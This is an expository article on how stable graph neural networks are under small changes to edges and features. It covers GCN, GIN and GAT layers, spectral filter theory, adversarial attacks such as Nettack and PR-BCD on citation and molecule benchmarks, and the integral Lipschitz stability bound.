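# Stability of graph neural networks under small input changes, and how training data and optimisation shape it

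## Graph neural networks and what it means for their outputs to be stable

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as its input. A graph consists of nodes and edges, where each edge links a pair of nodes. Nodes and edges can represent atoms and the bonds between them, social network accounts and their connections, or research papers and their citations. Each node usually has features, a list of numbers that might encode an atom's type or which words occur in a paper. A GNN computes a vector for each node, called its embedding, by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. A final step turns the embeddings into a prediction.

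Because the edges are part of the input, an error in them can alter the prediction even if every feature is correct. Ruiz, Gama and Ribeiro (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks*, describe a film recommender whose graph links films with similar ratings. The strength of each link is estimated from a limited number of ratings, so the graph is always somewhat wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, point to bot accounts that add or remove connections to mislead a fake-news detector. A trained GNN's output is stable if small changes of this kind alter it only slightly. Researchers also use "stable" for properties of training, and a result about one kind of stability does not necessarily apply to another.

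For a graph with $n$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $n \times n$ table whose entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge links nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. If the edges have weights, the weight replaces the 1. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of features per node. The degree of a node is the number of its edges.

### Two tasks and three benchmark datasets

In node classification, the model predicts a label for each node of a graph. The usual test case is Cora, a network of 2,708 research papers in seven subject classes, with 5,429 citation links and 1,433 features per paper that record which words it contains. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on only 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, and tested on 1,000 others. The test papers, with their words and citations, are already in the graph during training, and only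 their labels are missing. Researchers call this setting transductive. In an inductive setting, the test graphs or nodes stay out of training altogether. The number of links per paper in Cora varies widely. The average is about four, but the best-connected paper has 168, according to *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* (Gany, Landrier and colleagues, 2026).

In graph classification, each example is a whole graph with a single label, so the model needs a readout step, such as summing all node embeddings, to get one vector for the graph. MUTAG, a standard dataset for this task, contains 188 nitro compounds. According to *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph methods in chemistry, 125 of them have high mutagenic activity in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium* and 63 have little or none. The molecules have about 18 nodes and 20 edges on average, according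 to *Dynamics Based Features For Graph Classification* (2017). ENZYMES contains 600 protein structures from the BRENDA enzyme database, divided into six enzyme classes, with about 33 nodes and 62 edges on average. It is available in the *TUDataset* (2020) collection.

Results on MUTAG need to be interpreted with some caution. A program that labelled every compound mutagenic would be right 66.5 per cent of the time, so an accuracy of 70 per cent is a weak result. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, also noted that a validation set, the data used to choose a model's settings, would contain only 18 molecules. They called selection using so few molecules "extremely unstable". Classifying one more or one fewer molecule correctly changes the accuracy by more than five percentage points.

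### One layer of a GCN, a GIN and a GAT

Most GNNs follow a scheme that Xu and colleagues set out in general form. In each layer, a node aggregates its neighbours' current vectors and combines the result with its own vector. After $k$ layers, the node's embedding depends on everything within $k$ steps of it. The three models that recur in work on stability differ mainly in how they aggregate.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling takes a normalised average. If $H^{(l)}$ is the matrix of node vectors at layer $l$, with $H^{(0)} = X$, then

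$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $\tilde A = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with an added link from each node to itself, $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of the resulting degrees $\tilde d_i$, and $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that training adjusts. The function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately and is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. In the sum for node $i$, the vector of neighbour $j$ is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$. If node $i$ has three neighbours, then $\tilde d_i = 4$, so a neighbour that also has three links gets weight 1/4 and a neighbour with 99 links gets weight 1/20.

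The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu and colleagues designed, adds the neighbours up without any division:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\left(\left(1+\epsilon^{(k)}\right) h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in \mathcal N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\right).$$

$\mathcal N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, the MLP is a small ordinary neural network, and $\epsilon$ is a number that can be fixed at zero or learned in training. A GIN uses a sum because an average cannot distinguish two identical neighbours from three. This difference matters when features carry no information. On a two-class dataset of Reddit discussion threads in which every node had the same feature, a GIN reached 92.4 per cent accuracy, while the averaging versions reached 50.0 per cent, which is chance level. Summing also makes a GIN more sensitive to a changed edge, because a new neighbour adds its whole vector to the sum, whereas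 an average over a hundred neighbours would move by roughly a hundredth of that.

In the graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, the weights of the average depend on the features. The layer gives each neighbour $j$ of node $i$, and node $i$ itself, a score, and then turns the scores into weights:

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(a^\top [\,h_i W \,\|\, h_j W\,]\right), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, h_j W\Big).$$

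The bars $\|$ join two vectors end to end, and the vector $a$ is learned along with $W$. LeakyReLU is a ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, which keeps the output within the range of the neighbours' transformed vectors, but a single new edge can still receive most of the weight. Suppose a node and its only neighbour both have score 0, so each gets weight 1/2. If a second neighbour with score 2 is added, it gets about 79 per cent of the weight.

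### Graph signals, filters and frequencies

Much of the theory of stability treats GNNs in the language of signal processing. A graph signal is one number per node, written as a vector $x$, and a feature matrix is several such signals side by side. A graph shift operator $S$ is a matrix that encodes the graph, with zeros for every pair of distinct nodes that no edge links. The common choices are the adjacency matrix $A$ and the Laplacian $L = D - A$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. Multiplying $x$ by $S$ once passes values along one edge. A graph filter is a function of $S$, usually a polynomial,

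$$g(S)\,x = \sum_{k=0}^{K} c_k S^k x,$$

so it mixes values from up to $K$ steps away. A GCN layer is a very simple filter, of order one, followed by weights and a ReLU. The sum in a GIN is also a filter of order one. A GAT falls outside this family, because its mixing weights change with the features, and theorems about graph filters therefore do not cover it directly.

Frequency on a graph is defined using the eigenvectors of $S$, the signals $v$ that $S$ only rescales, so that $Sv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. In a graph of two nodes joined by one edge, the Laplacian turns the constant signal $(1, 1)$ into zero, so its eigenvalue is 0, and doubles the alternating signal $(1, -1)$, so its eigenvalue is 2. In larger graphs too, signals with large Laplacian eigenvalues differ sharply across edges, so these eigenvalues correspond to high frequencies. The order is reversed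 for the adjacency matrix. In the same two-node example, its eigenvalue is 1 for the constant signal and −1 for the alternating signal.

If $S$ is symmetric, any signal is a sum of eigenvectors of $S$. The filter multiplies the component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $h(\lambda) = \sum_k c_k \lambda^k$, where $h$ is the filter's frequency response. Ruiz and colleagues stress that the curve $h$ depends only on the coefficients $c_k$, while the graph determines the eigenvalues at which it is evaluated. Changing the graph shifts these eigenvalues and rotates the eigenvectors. If $h$ is steep where an eigenvalue shifts, the output can change a lot.

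Measuring such changes requires a norm for matrices and a measure of sensitivity for functions. The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Deleting one edge changes the adjacency matrix by a matrix of spectral norm 1. Deleting four edges that share no node also gives 1, but deleting four edges at the same node gives 2, so the norm depends on where the edges lie as well as on their number. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, is the same for both sets of four edges.

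A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change. The function $f(x) = 3x$ triples every input change, so its constant is 3. Among activation functions, the ReLU has constant 1 and the S-shaped sigmoid has constant 1/4. A GNN has two inputs, the features and the graph, and a separate constant for each. Ruiz and colleagues treat the feature constant as trivial to derive from operator norms, and their theorems concern the graph constant.

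### What changes, and whether it changes before or after training

A perturbation can change node features or edge weights, or add or delete edges. Features and weights can change by arbitrarily small amounts, but the smallest change to unweighted edges is adding or deleting one, so "small" has to mean few edges or little change relative to the rest of the graph. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018) distinguishes structure attacks from feature attacks and limits the attacker to a maximum number of changes, called a budget. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) also lists the insertion and removal of nodes. Some theorems instead assume relative perturbations, which scale with the existing edge weights.

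The effect of a changed edge also depends on when the change happens. In evasion, the attacker leaves training alone and perturbs the input of a finished model. With trained weights $\theta$, a set $\Phi(G)$ of permitted graphs and a measure $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}$ of the attacker's success, the problem is

$$\max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}\left(f_\theta(\hat G)\right).$$

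In poisoning, the attacker perturbs the data before the model trains on it, so $\theta$ depends on $\hat G$. This makes the attacker's problem harder, since every candidate perturbation leads to a different trained model. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still makes the same distinction between evasion and poisoning. The two are easy to confuse on Cora because the same graph is used for training and testing. The 2018 work on attacks treated retraining on the altered graph as the main case and fixed weights as a simpler variant. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) associates evasion chiefly with inductive learning and poisoning with transductive learning. A bound on output stability applies to evasion but not directly to poisoning.

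### Why renumbering the nodes must not count as a change

The numbering of nodes in a data file is arbitrary. For example, a path of three nodes might have edges 1–2 and 2–3. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 changes the edges to 1–2 and 1–3. A program that compares the two adjacency matrices entry by entry would report one deleted edge and one added edge, although the graph is the same.

GNNs respect this symmetry. A permutation matrix $P$ has a single 1 in each row and column. Reordering the nodes with $P$ turns the signal $x$ into $Px$ and the shift operator $S$ into $PSP^\top$. Since $P^\top P = I$, the inner factors cancel in every power, which gives $(PSP^\top)^k P x = P S^k x$. The output of a filter on the renumbered graph is therefore the old output in the new order, a property called permutation equivariance. Functions like the ReLU preserve this property because they act on each entry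 separately, so a GNN made of such layers is also equivariant. So is a GAT, because its sums over neighbours do not depend on the order of the terms. With a sum as readout, renumbering the nodes does not change the embedding of the whole graph.

A definition of stability has to respect the symmetry too. Ruiz and colleagues compare the model's outputs on $S$ and on the perturbed operator $\hat S$ under the most favourable renumbering:

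$$\min_{P}\ \max_{\|X\|=1}\ \left\|\Phi(X; S) - \Phi(X; P^\top \hat S P)\right\|.$$

The maximum picks the input of unit size with the largest difference, and the minimum picks the numbering that best aligns the two graphs. When nodes have a lasting identity, as papers in Cora do, one can skip the minimum and compare node by node, as Gany and colleagues do. Skipping it cannot make the distance smaller, so an upper limit on the direct distance is also an upper limit on the aligned distance.

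### Four meanings of "stable"

| Property | What stays fixed | What varies | What one measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding stability | The trained weights | The input graph or its features | The distance between the old and new embeddings |
| Label stability | The trained weights | The input, within a budget | Whether the top-scoring class stays the same |
| Training-set stability | The learning algorithm and its settings | The training data, often a single example | How far the learned weights or predictions move |
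| Convergence of training | The data and the architecture | The number of training steps | Whether the loss and the weights settle |

A graph neural network's embeddings can be stable when its predicted labels are not, and vice versa. A predicted label changes only when the scores shift enough to close the margin, which is the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of the runner-up. A tiny shift can reverse the order of scores of 2.1 and 2.0, but reversing 9 and 1 takes a much larger one. Limiting how far the embedding can move is therefore not enough on its own to provide a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted perturbation changes a given label.

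Zhang and colleagues measured embedding drift and accuracy on MUTAG. They trained ten models of each type on 80 per cent of the molecules, then kept the weights fixed and changed 5 per cent of the edges in the test molecules. A simplified GIN scored 82.9 per cent on the unaltered graphs. Random edge changes moved its embeddings by an average of 28.6 in the Frobenius norm, and accuracy fell to 70.5 per cent. Edge changes chosen to cause a large average drift moved the embeddings by 96.3, but accuracy fell only to 76.6 per cent. The order of these two results may be chance, because accuracy varied by five to eight points across the ten models and the test set had only about 38 molecules. Still, more than tripling the drift caused no visible extra loss of accuracy. The GCN's embeddings drifted by only 3.1, yet its accuracy fell from 70.0 to 42.9 per cent. Raw distances are not comparable between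 models, because doubling all the final scores doubles the drift without changing any label. Drift and accuracy loss are more closely linked within a single model. Across three datasets and three architectures, the chosen perturbations always caused the largest drift, and in eight of nine cases they also caused the largest loss of accuracy.

In learning theory, training-set stability is called algorithmic stability. It measures how much a model changes when one training example is changed and the same algorithm is run again. *Stability and Generalization of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) analysed this for a one-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of making many small weight corrections. It linked the gap between training error and test error to the largest eigenvalue of the graph filter. Training-set stability does not guarantee stable outputs,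 because an algorithm that returned the same weights for every dataset would have perfect training-set stability, yet the output of a network with those weights could still change sharply when an edge is deleted.

Stability can also mean that training settles down. Veličković and colleagues used the word this way, not for the response to perturbed graphs, when they ran several attention computations in parallel within each layer "to stabilize the learning process". Kipf and Welling chose the normalisation in their formula for a similar reason. An earlier version used the operator $I + D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$, whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, and they warned that applying it repeatedly in a deep network could make values explode or vanish. Ten such layers can enlarge a signal by a factor of $2^{10} = 1024$, even without the effect of the trained weights. The operator they adopted has spectral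 norm 1, which also limits how much a perturbation can grow from layer to layer. A GIN has no such built-in limit. With $\epsilon = 0$, Gany and colleagues bound the amplification in its aggregation step by one plus the maximum degree, which is 169 per layer on Cora.

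## Why a small change to a graph can change a prediction sharply

A GIN's amplification factor of 169 on Cora comes from the paper with the most links in the network. In practice, predictions usually change most easily for nodes with few links.

### One edge in a small neighbourhood

Suppose a layer averages the scores of a node's neighbours, and a positive average means class A. A node has two neighbours, both with score +1, so its average is 1. If someone adds a link to a third node with score −3, the average becomes (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −0.33 and the label changes. A node with twenty neighbours at +1 would fall only to (20 − 3)/21 = 0.81. In general, if a node has $d$ neighbours with average score $m$, a new neighbour with score $x$ shifts the average by

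$$\frac{x-m}{d+1}.$$

A sum, by contrast, falls by 3 in both cases, from 2 to −1 for the first node and from 20 to 17 for the second. The second node keeps its label only because its twenty agreeing neighbours had given it a high total.

In a GCN, the effect of a new edge depends on the degrees of both nodes it connects. Suppose the edge raises the target's $\tilde d$ from 3 to 4. A new neighbour with no other links enters with weight $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 2} \approx 0.35$, while one with 98 other links enters with weight 0.05. If their features are the same, an attacker therefore has more effect by linking the target to a node with few links than to one with many. The new edge also cuts the weight of each of the two old neighbours by about 13 per cent, because it raises the target's degree.

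Altered features enter the average with the same weights, so a node's degree should matter for them too. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reports that feature attacks succeeded, on average, 95 per cent of the time against low-degree nodes and 12 per cent of the time against high-degree ones.

### Errors that spread through the layers

The way layers aggregate determines whether an error at one node grows as it passes through them. In a simplified example without trained weights or activation functions, every node has ten neighbours and the value of one node is raised by 1. If each layer adds a node's own value to those of its neighbours, eleven nodes receive the full error after one layer. The total error over all nodes is 121 after two layers and 1,331 after three. If each layer averages the same eleven values instead, the total stays at 1 and is spread over more nodes.

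Averaging is less stable in a graph with uneven degrees. If a hub has 100 neighbours with no other links and the hub's value rises by 1, each neighbour averages that value with its own and rises by 0.5, so the changes at the neighbours add up to 50. The GCN's normalisation passes on only 0.07 to each neighbour, or about 7 in total. Trained weights can then enlarge the change further.

A changed edge affects a prediction more than a changed feature does, because every layer uses the edge. The second layer passes on the error from the first and adds a new one, because it also combines vectors along the wrong edges.

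An attack usually has less effect when it changes edges further from the target node. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, studied a two-layer linear GNN on a simplified graph where nearby nodes have equal degrees and most edges join nodes of the same class. They proved that changing the target's own edges increases the attacker's objective more than changing edges further away.

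### Predictions close to the boundary

Adding a single neighbour can change the label of a high-degree node if its existing neighbours disagree. Suppose a node has twenty neighbours, eleven at +1 and nine at −1, so that their average is 0.1. A new neighbour at −3 shifts the average by only 0.15, but this makes it negative (−0.05) and changes the label.

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy across a whole graph should therefore target correct predictions with small margins. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, proved that attacking these nodes in order of increasing margin is optimal under the simplifying assumptions that the attacked nodes do not share neighbourhoods and that the number of edits a node requires depends only on its margin. Earlier attacks mostly tried to increase the cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rises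 as the model becomes less confident in the correct class. On PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, such an attack used many of its permitted edits on papers that the model already misclassified, which could raise the loss without lowering accuracy. When Geisler and colleagues restricted the loss to correctly classified nodes, one gradient-based attack caused about twice the drop in accuracy.

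### Eigenvectors used as features

Some models can jump even when edge weights change by a tiny amount. Graph transformers let every node attend to every other node, so many of them need positional encodings, extra features that describe a node's place in the graph. A common choice is to give each node its entries in the Laplacian eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors are unstable when two eigenvalues lie close together. Compare the matrices

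$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1+e&0\\0&1-e\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&e\\e&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices $M_1$ and $M_2$ both have eigenvalues $1+e$ and $1-e$, and their difference has spectral norm $\sqrt2\,e$, or about 0.0014 for $e = 0.001$. But the eigenvectors of $M_1$ point along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, while those of $M_2$ point along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which is 45 degrees away however small $e$ becomes.

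A standard approximation from matrix perturbation theory, which Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, used to build attacks, shows where the jump comes from. If a symmetric matrix changes by $E$, its eigenvector $v_i$ moves towards another eigenvector $v_j$ by roughly

$$\frac{v_j^\top E\, v_i}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}.$$

In the example, the numerator has size $e$ and the denominator has size $2e$, so $e$ cancels and the ratio is 1/2.

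The same thing happens in a simple graph of four nodes joined in a square and numbered in order around it. The second and third eigenvalues of the Laplacian are both 2. If the edge 1–2 becomes slightly stronger than the others, the second eigenvector is $(1,1,-1,-1)/2$. If the edge 2–3 becomes slightly stronger instead, the second eigenvector is $(1,-1,-1,1)/2$, at a right angle to the previous one. Nodes 1 and 2 have the same value in the first case and opposite values in the second. The sign of an eigenvector is also arbitrary, because $-v$ is an eigenvector whenever $v$ is.

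A stable positional encoding has to avoid relying on individual eigenvectors. One solution is to combine them with weights that vary smoothly with the eigenvalue:

$$\sum_i \phi(\lambda_i)\, v_i v_i^\top.$$

Reversing the sign of $v_i$ does not change the sum, because $v_i$ appears twice and the signs cancel. If two eigenvalues nearly coincide, their eigenvectors receive nearly equal weights, so a rotation between them has little effect. With $\phi(\lambda)=\lambda^2$, the results for $M_1$ and $M_2$ differ only by an amount of order $e$. The sum is the graph filter $\phi(S)$, so stability again requires a frequency response that is not too steep. However, a flatter $\phi$ makes eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues harder to tell apart.

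Another solution uses random walks. GRIT, a graph transformer from 2023, encodes the probability that a walk that starts at one node and follows random edges is at another node after a given number of steps. These probabilities vary continuously with the edge weights as long as no node loses all its edges.

### Nettack and the first attacks

The paper *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* introduced Nettack, an attack that targets a single chosen node. Nettack selects its changes using a simplified two-layer GCN with the ReLU removed, whose class scores are $\hat A^2 X W$, where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix. For each permitted change to an edge or feature, it calculates how much the score of the highest-scoring wrong class would rise relative to that of the correct class. It makes the most damaging change and repeats the calculation until it reaches the allowed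 number of changes. To keep the changes inconspicuous, it rejects edge changes that would noticeably alter the degree distribution, and words that would look out of place among the node's other words.

The budget was the target's degree plus two. In each of five random splits, the test used 40 target nodes, including the ten correctly classified with the most confidence and the ten correctly classified with the least. The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN classified correctly.

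| Dataset | Unaltered graph | Nettack | Random links to other classes | Nettack through neighbours only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 90 | 1 | 61 | 67 |
| Citeseer | 88 | 2 | 60 | 62 |
| Political blogs | 93 | 6 | 36 | 86 |

These figures measure poisoning, because the GCN was retrained on the altered graph, but the paper reports that direct attacks were also extremely successful with fixed weights. In the last column, Nettack could manipulate only five randomly chosen neighbours of the target. Those results show that errors spread along edges, though this indirect attack was much weaker than a direct one.

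A high degree gave nodes little protection in this experiment. After the attack, the GCN correctly classified 0.3 per cent of targets with one to five links and 5 per cent of those with more than 100. A likely reason is the attack budget, which allowed 102 changes for a node with 100 links. Degree has a much larger effect when every node gets the same small budget, as in the 2026 benchmark.

Dai, Li and colleagues published *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* in the same year. According to the survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018), their attacks changed only the graph structure and were effective for both node and graph classification. They used reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error guided by rewards, to search for edits. For node classification, they only deleted edges. They also attacked a financial transaction network with 2.5 million nodes, with a limit of one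 deleted edge, as Geisler and colleagues point out.

### Larger graphs and more realistic budgets

An attack that stores a value for every pair of nodes runs out of memory on large graphs, and needs about 20 GB even on PubMed. Geisler and colleagues avoided this with Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD), which considers only a random block of node pairs at a time. It gives each pair a probability of being flipped, which means removing an existing edge or adding a missing one. Gradient steps raise the probability where a flip would help the attack, and the method then reduces the probabilities to fit the budget. It keeps promising pairs, replaces the others with new random ones, and finally samples the flips from the probabilities.

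With the weights fixed, the PR-BCD attack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML from 82.7 to 64.5 per cent when allowed to change up to 10 per cent of the edges. On Products, a graph with 2.4 million nodes, changing roughly 2 per cent of the edges pushed accuracy below 60 per cent, about the level of a neural network that ignores the edges. When the attack targeted single nodes and could change a number of edges up to a quarter of the target's degree, it succeeded against 38 per cent of targets on Cora-ML and 92 per cent on arXiv, a larger citation graph with about 169,000 papers. A larger graph offers more candidates for a harmful new link, which may partly explain why the large graphs did worse.

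An attack budget set as a percentage of all edges can be misleading. Without a separate limit for each node, an attacker can replace entire neighbourhoods while changing only a small part of the whole graph. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that a 5 per cent budget on Cora-ML allows 798 edge changes, while the average degree is 5.68. They proposed an attack that limits changes both to each node and to the whole graph.

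Gosch and colleagues also identified a flaw in robustness tests that use nodes already present during training. A model could store the clean training graph and substitute it for any graph it receives later. They proved that such a model would be perfectly robust with no loss of accuracy, although it would have learned nothing useful about new nodes. This flaw can make a defence look more effective than it is, but it does not weaken the evidence that ordinary GNNs are fragile.

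### Graph transformers under attack

Foth and colleagues tested five graph transformers with fixed weights. Gradient-based attacks do not apply directly to most of these models because quantities such as shortest-path distances change in jumps. So the researchers built continuous versions that give the same output as the originals on any ordinary graph, and used them to find harmful edits.

Their most realistic test was fake news detection on UPFD, a collection of news items, each with its tree of retweets. The attack added existing users from other trees as if they had retweeted the item. Changes to 2 per cent of the edges could halve a transformer's accuracy, and a GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers. On CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs for node classification, the transformers were more robust than GATs when the attack could change only a small share of the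 edges, so neither type of model is more stable in general.

The Spectral Attention Network (SAN) takes Laplacian eigenvectors as input, yet it was surprisingly robust on both UPFD datasets, so the eigenvector problem did not predict which transformers would fail. SAN may have seemed robust partly because the attack was weak. On Reddit Threads, where the task is to recognise discussions from the pattern of replies, the attack built for SAN did less damage than edits computed against a GCN. Foth and colleagues suggest that their approximation of the eigenvectors may have added noise to the gradients.

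### Random edits and chosen ones

A random edit seldom touches a given node, because in a graph with $n$ nodes a randomly chosen pair includes that node with probability $2/n$, which is less than 0.1 per cent on Cora. But an attacker can place every edit next to the target node and choose neighbours that all shift its score in the same direction. An attack can also choose edits for their average effect over many inputs, as the Prob-PGD attack of Zhang and colleagues does.

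Foth and colleagues tested whether a larger random search could make up for the lack of a gradient. They tried many random perturbations and kept the most damaging one, allowing as many model evaluations as the gradient-based attack used. This never worked well on Reddit Threads, but on CLUSTER even a single random perturbation did considerable damage. Each cluster in that dataset has only one labelled node, so a few edits near those nodes can remove most of the information about the classes.

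The 2026 benchmark compared seven attacks, including a simple baseline that selects nodes by their degree and features, without gradients or a surrogate model. Each run targeted 50 nodes that the model had classified correctly. With fixed weights and a single changed edge, the baseline caused a GCN to misclassify 13 per cent of targets on Cora, 15 per cent on Citeseer and 11 per cent on PubMed. The best attack on each dataset reached 32, 35 and 36 per cent. On arXiv, the strongest attack that finished within 120 hours misled a GCN on 37 per cent of targets with one edge and 59 per cent with five, compared with 16 and 37 per cent for the baseline. Optimisation thus roughly doubled or tripled the number of targets misclassified after a one-edge change, but a simple rule for selecting nodes was enough to change a noticeable share of predictions.

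Among the four undefended architectures in the benchmark, GraphSAGE was the most resilient on the three smaller citation networks. Nettack misled it on 44.8 per cent of targets, averaged over budgets of one to five edges, with the model's weights fixed. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own vector separate from the average of its neighbours, so a changed edge leaves part of its input unaffected. Zhu and colleagues proved for their simplified model that weighting the node's own vector heavily enough reduces the damage from an edit. GIN came second at 48.5 per cent, although it sums the neighbours' vectors and so lacks the protection of averaging. The benchmark used the same surrogate model for each attack, whatever the victim. Nettack's surrogate is a simplified GCN, so its edits may have been less suited to GIN.

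## Worst-case bounds from the frequency response of graph filters

A stability bound covers every perturbation up to a given size, whereas an attack shows only that one particular edit is harmful. In *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019) proved the bound on which much of the later theory builds. They were motivated by graphs that are estimated from data or change over time, rather than by deliberate attacks. Their theorems assume that only the graph changes, while the weights and input signal stay fixed. The shift operator $S$ must be symmetric, and the perturbed graph must have the same number of nodes. The results apply to models built from graph filters, such as the GCN, but not to the GAT.

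### Absolute and relative perturbations

In the absolute model, the perturbation is whatever remains after the renumbering $P$ that aligns the two graphs best:

$$P^\top \hat S P = S + E, \qquad \|S-\hat S\|_{\mathcal P} = \min_P \|E\|.$$

The norm is the spectral norm. Gama and colleagues measure the distance between two filters in the same way.

An absolute perturbation takes no account of how strong the existing edges are. A change of 0.1 is minor for an edge of weight 10 and enormous for one of weight 0.01, yet both count the same. The relative model therefore multiplies the error by the graph itself:

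$$P^\top \hat S P = S + ES + SE.$$

The size of the perturbation is again the smallest possible $\|E\|$. If $E$ is diagonal with entries $e_i$, the weight $s_{ij}$ becomes $(1+e_i+e_j)\,s_{ij}$. Missing edges therefore stay missing, and an existing edge with $e_i = e_j = 0.05$ becomes 10 per cent stronger. If $E$ has entries off the diagonal, new edges can appear, and their weights tend to be larger where the surrounding weights are large.

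### Why slope times eigenvalue must stay bounded

If every edge weight grows by 10 per cent, the eigenvectors stay the same and every eigenvalue grows by 10 per cent, so an eigenvalue of 0.5 moves by 0.05 and an eigenvalue of 10 moves by 1. If the frequency response $h$ has slope 1 near both eigenvalues, the filter's response changes by about 0.05 at the first and about 1 at the second. The theory assumes $|h(\lambda)| \le 1$, so the second change is about as large as the maximum gain it allows.

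A Lipschitz filter, whose response satisfies $|h(\lambda_2)-h(\lambda_1)| \le C|\lambda_2-\lambda_1|$, does not prevent this. Its slope stays below $C$, but the shift in the eigenvalue has no limit. Gama and colleagues therefore require more of the filter. An integral Lipschitz filter satisfies

$$|h(\lambda_2)-h(\lambda_1)| \le C\,\frac{|\lambda_2-\lambda_1|}{|\lambda_1+\lambda_2|/2},$$

which implies $|\lambda h'(\lambda)| \le C$. The permitted slope shrinks as the eigenvalue grows. With $C=1$ it is 2 at eigenvalue 0.5 and 0.1 at eigenvalue 10, and a 10 per cent stretch then changes the response by about 0.1 in both places.

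Gama and colleagues describe such filters as arbitrarily selective near zero whatever the value of $C$. That is true of the gap between two eigenvalues but not of their ratio. For the response to rise from 0 to 1 between $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the definition requires

$$C \ge \frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{2(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)}.$$

Separating 0.001 from 0.002 takes $C = 1.5$, as does separating 10 from 20, but separating 10 from 10.001 takes $C \approx 10{,}000$.

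How much the condition matters also depends on the shift operator. The ordinary Laplacian can have very large eigenvalues; on Cora the largest is at least 169, because the best-connected paper has 168 links. The eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian never exceed 2, so on that range any filter with Lipschitz constant $C$ is also integral Lipschitz with constant at most $2C$. Normalisation also cancels a uniform stretch of the edges, since the degrees grow by the same factor as the weights. The problem that motivates the definition therefore arises mainly with unnormalised operators.

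A polynomial cannot stay flat indefinitely unless it is constant, so in practice the condition can hold only on a finite interval that contains the eigenvalues. That interval has to be chosen before training.

### The theorem for a single filter

Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on $\|E\|$ in the relative model, and let $n$ be the number of nodes. For an integral Lipschitz filter $g$ with constant $C$, Gama and colleagues prove that

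$$\|g(S)-g(\hat S)\|_{\mathcal P} \le 2C\left(1+\delta\sqrt n\right)\varepsilon + O(\varepsilon^2), \qquad \delta = \left(\|U-V\|+1\right)^2-1.$$

The columns of $V$ are the eigenvectors of $S$, and those of $U$ are the eigenvectors of the error matrix $E$. The misalignment between the two sets is measured by $\delta$. It is zero for a uniform stretch, because $E$ is then a multiple of the identity and every vector is an eigenvector. It never exceeds 8, since $\|U-V\|$ is at most 2. The filter's designer controls $C$, while $\delta$ depends on the perturbation and $n$ on the graph. The corresponding bound for absolute perturbations is $C(1+\delta\sqrt n)\,\varepsilon$, where $C$ is now the ordinary Lipschitz constant.

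The proof expands each power of the perturbed operator and keeps only the terms that contain $E$ once. It then applies the result to one eigenvector $v_i$ at a time and splits $E$ into a part that shares the eigenvectors of $S$ and a remainder of norm at most $\varepsilon\delta$. The aligned part only rescales $v_i$, by some number $m_i$ of size at most $\varepsilon$. Each term $c_kS^k$ of the filter contributes $2k\,m_i c_k \lambda_i^k$, and the sum over $k$ is

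$$2 m_i \sum_k k\,c_k\lambda_i^k = 2 m_i\,\lambda_i h'(\lambda_i).$$

This is the product of slope and eigenvalue from the stretching example, so the aligned part contributes at most $2C\varepsilon$.

The remainder mixes eigenvectors. It carries energy from $v_i$ to $v_j$ with the multiplier

$$\frac{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\,\bigl(h(\lambda_i)-h(\lambda_j)\bigr),$$

which the integral Lipschitz condition limits to $2C$. For each eigenvector the damage is therefore at most $2C\varepsilon\delta$. The proof adds up these amounts as if all $n$ contributions pointed in the same direction, and that step produces the factor $\sqrt n$.

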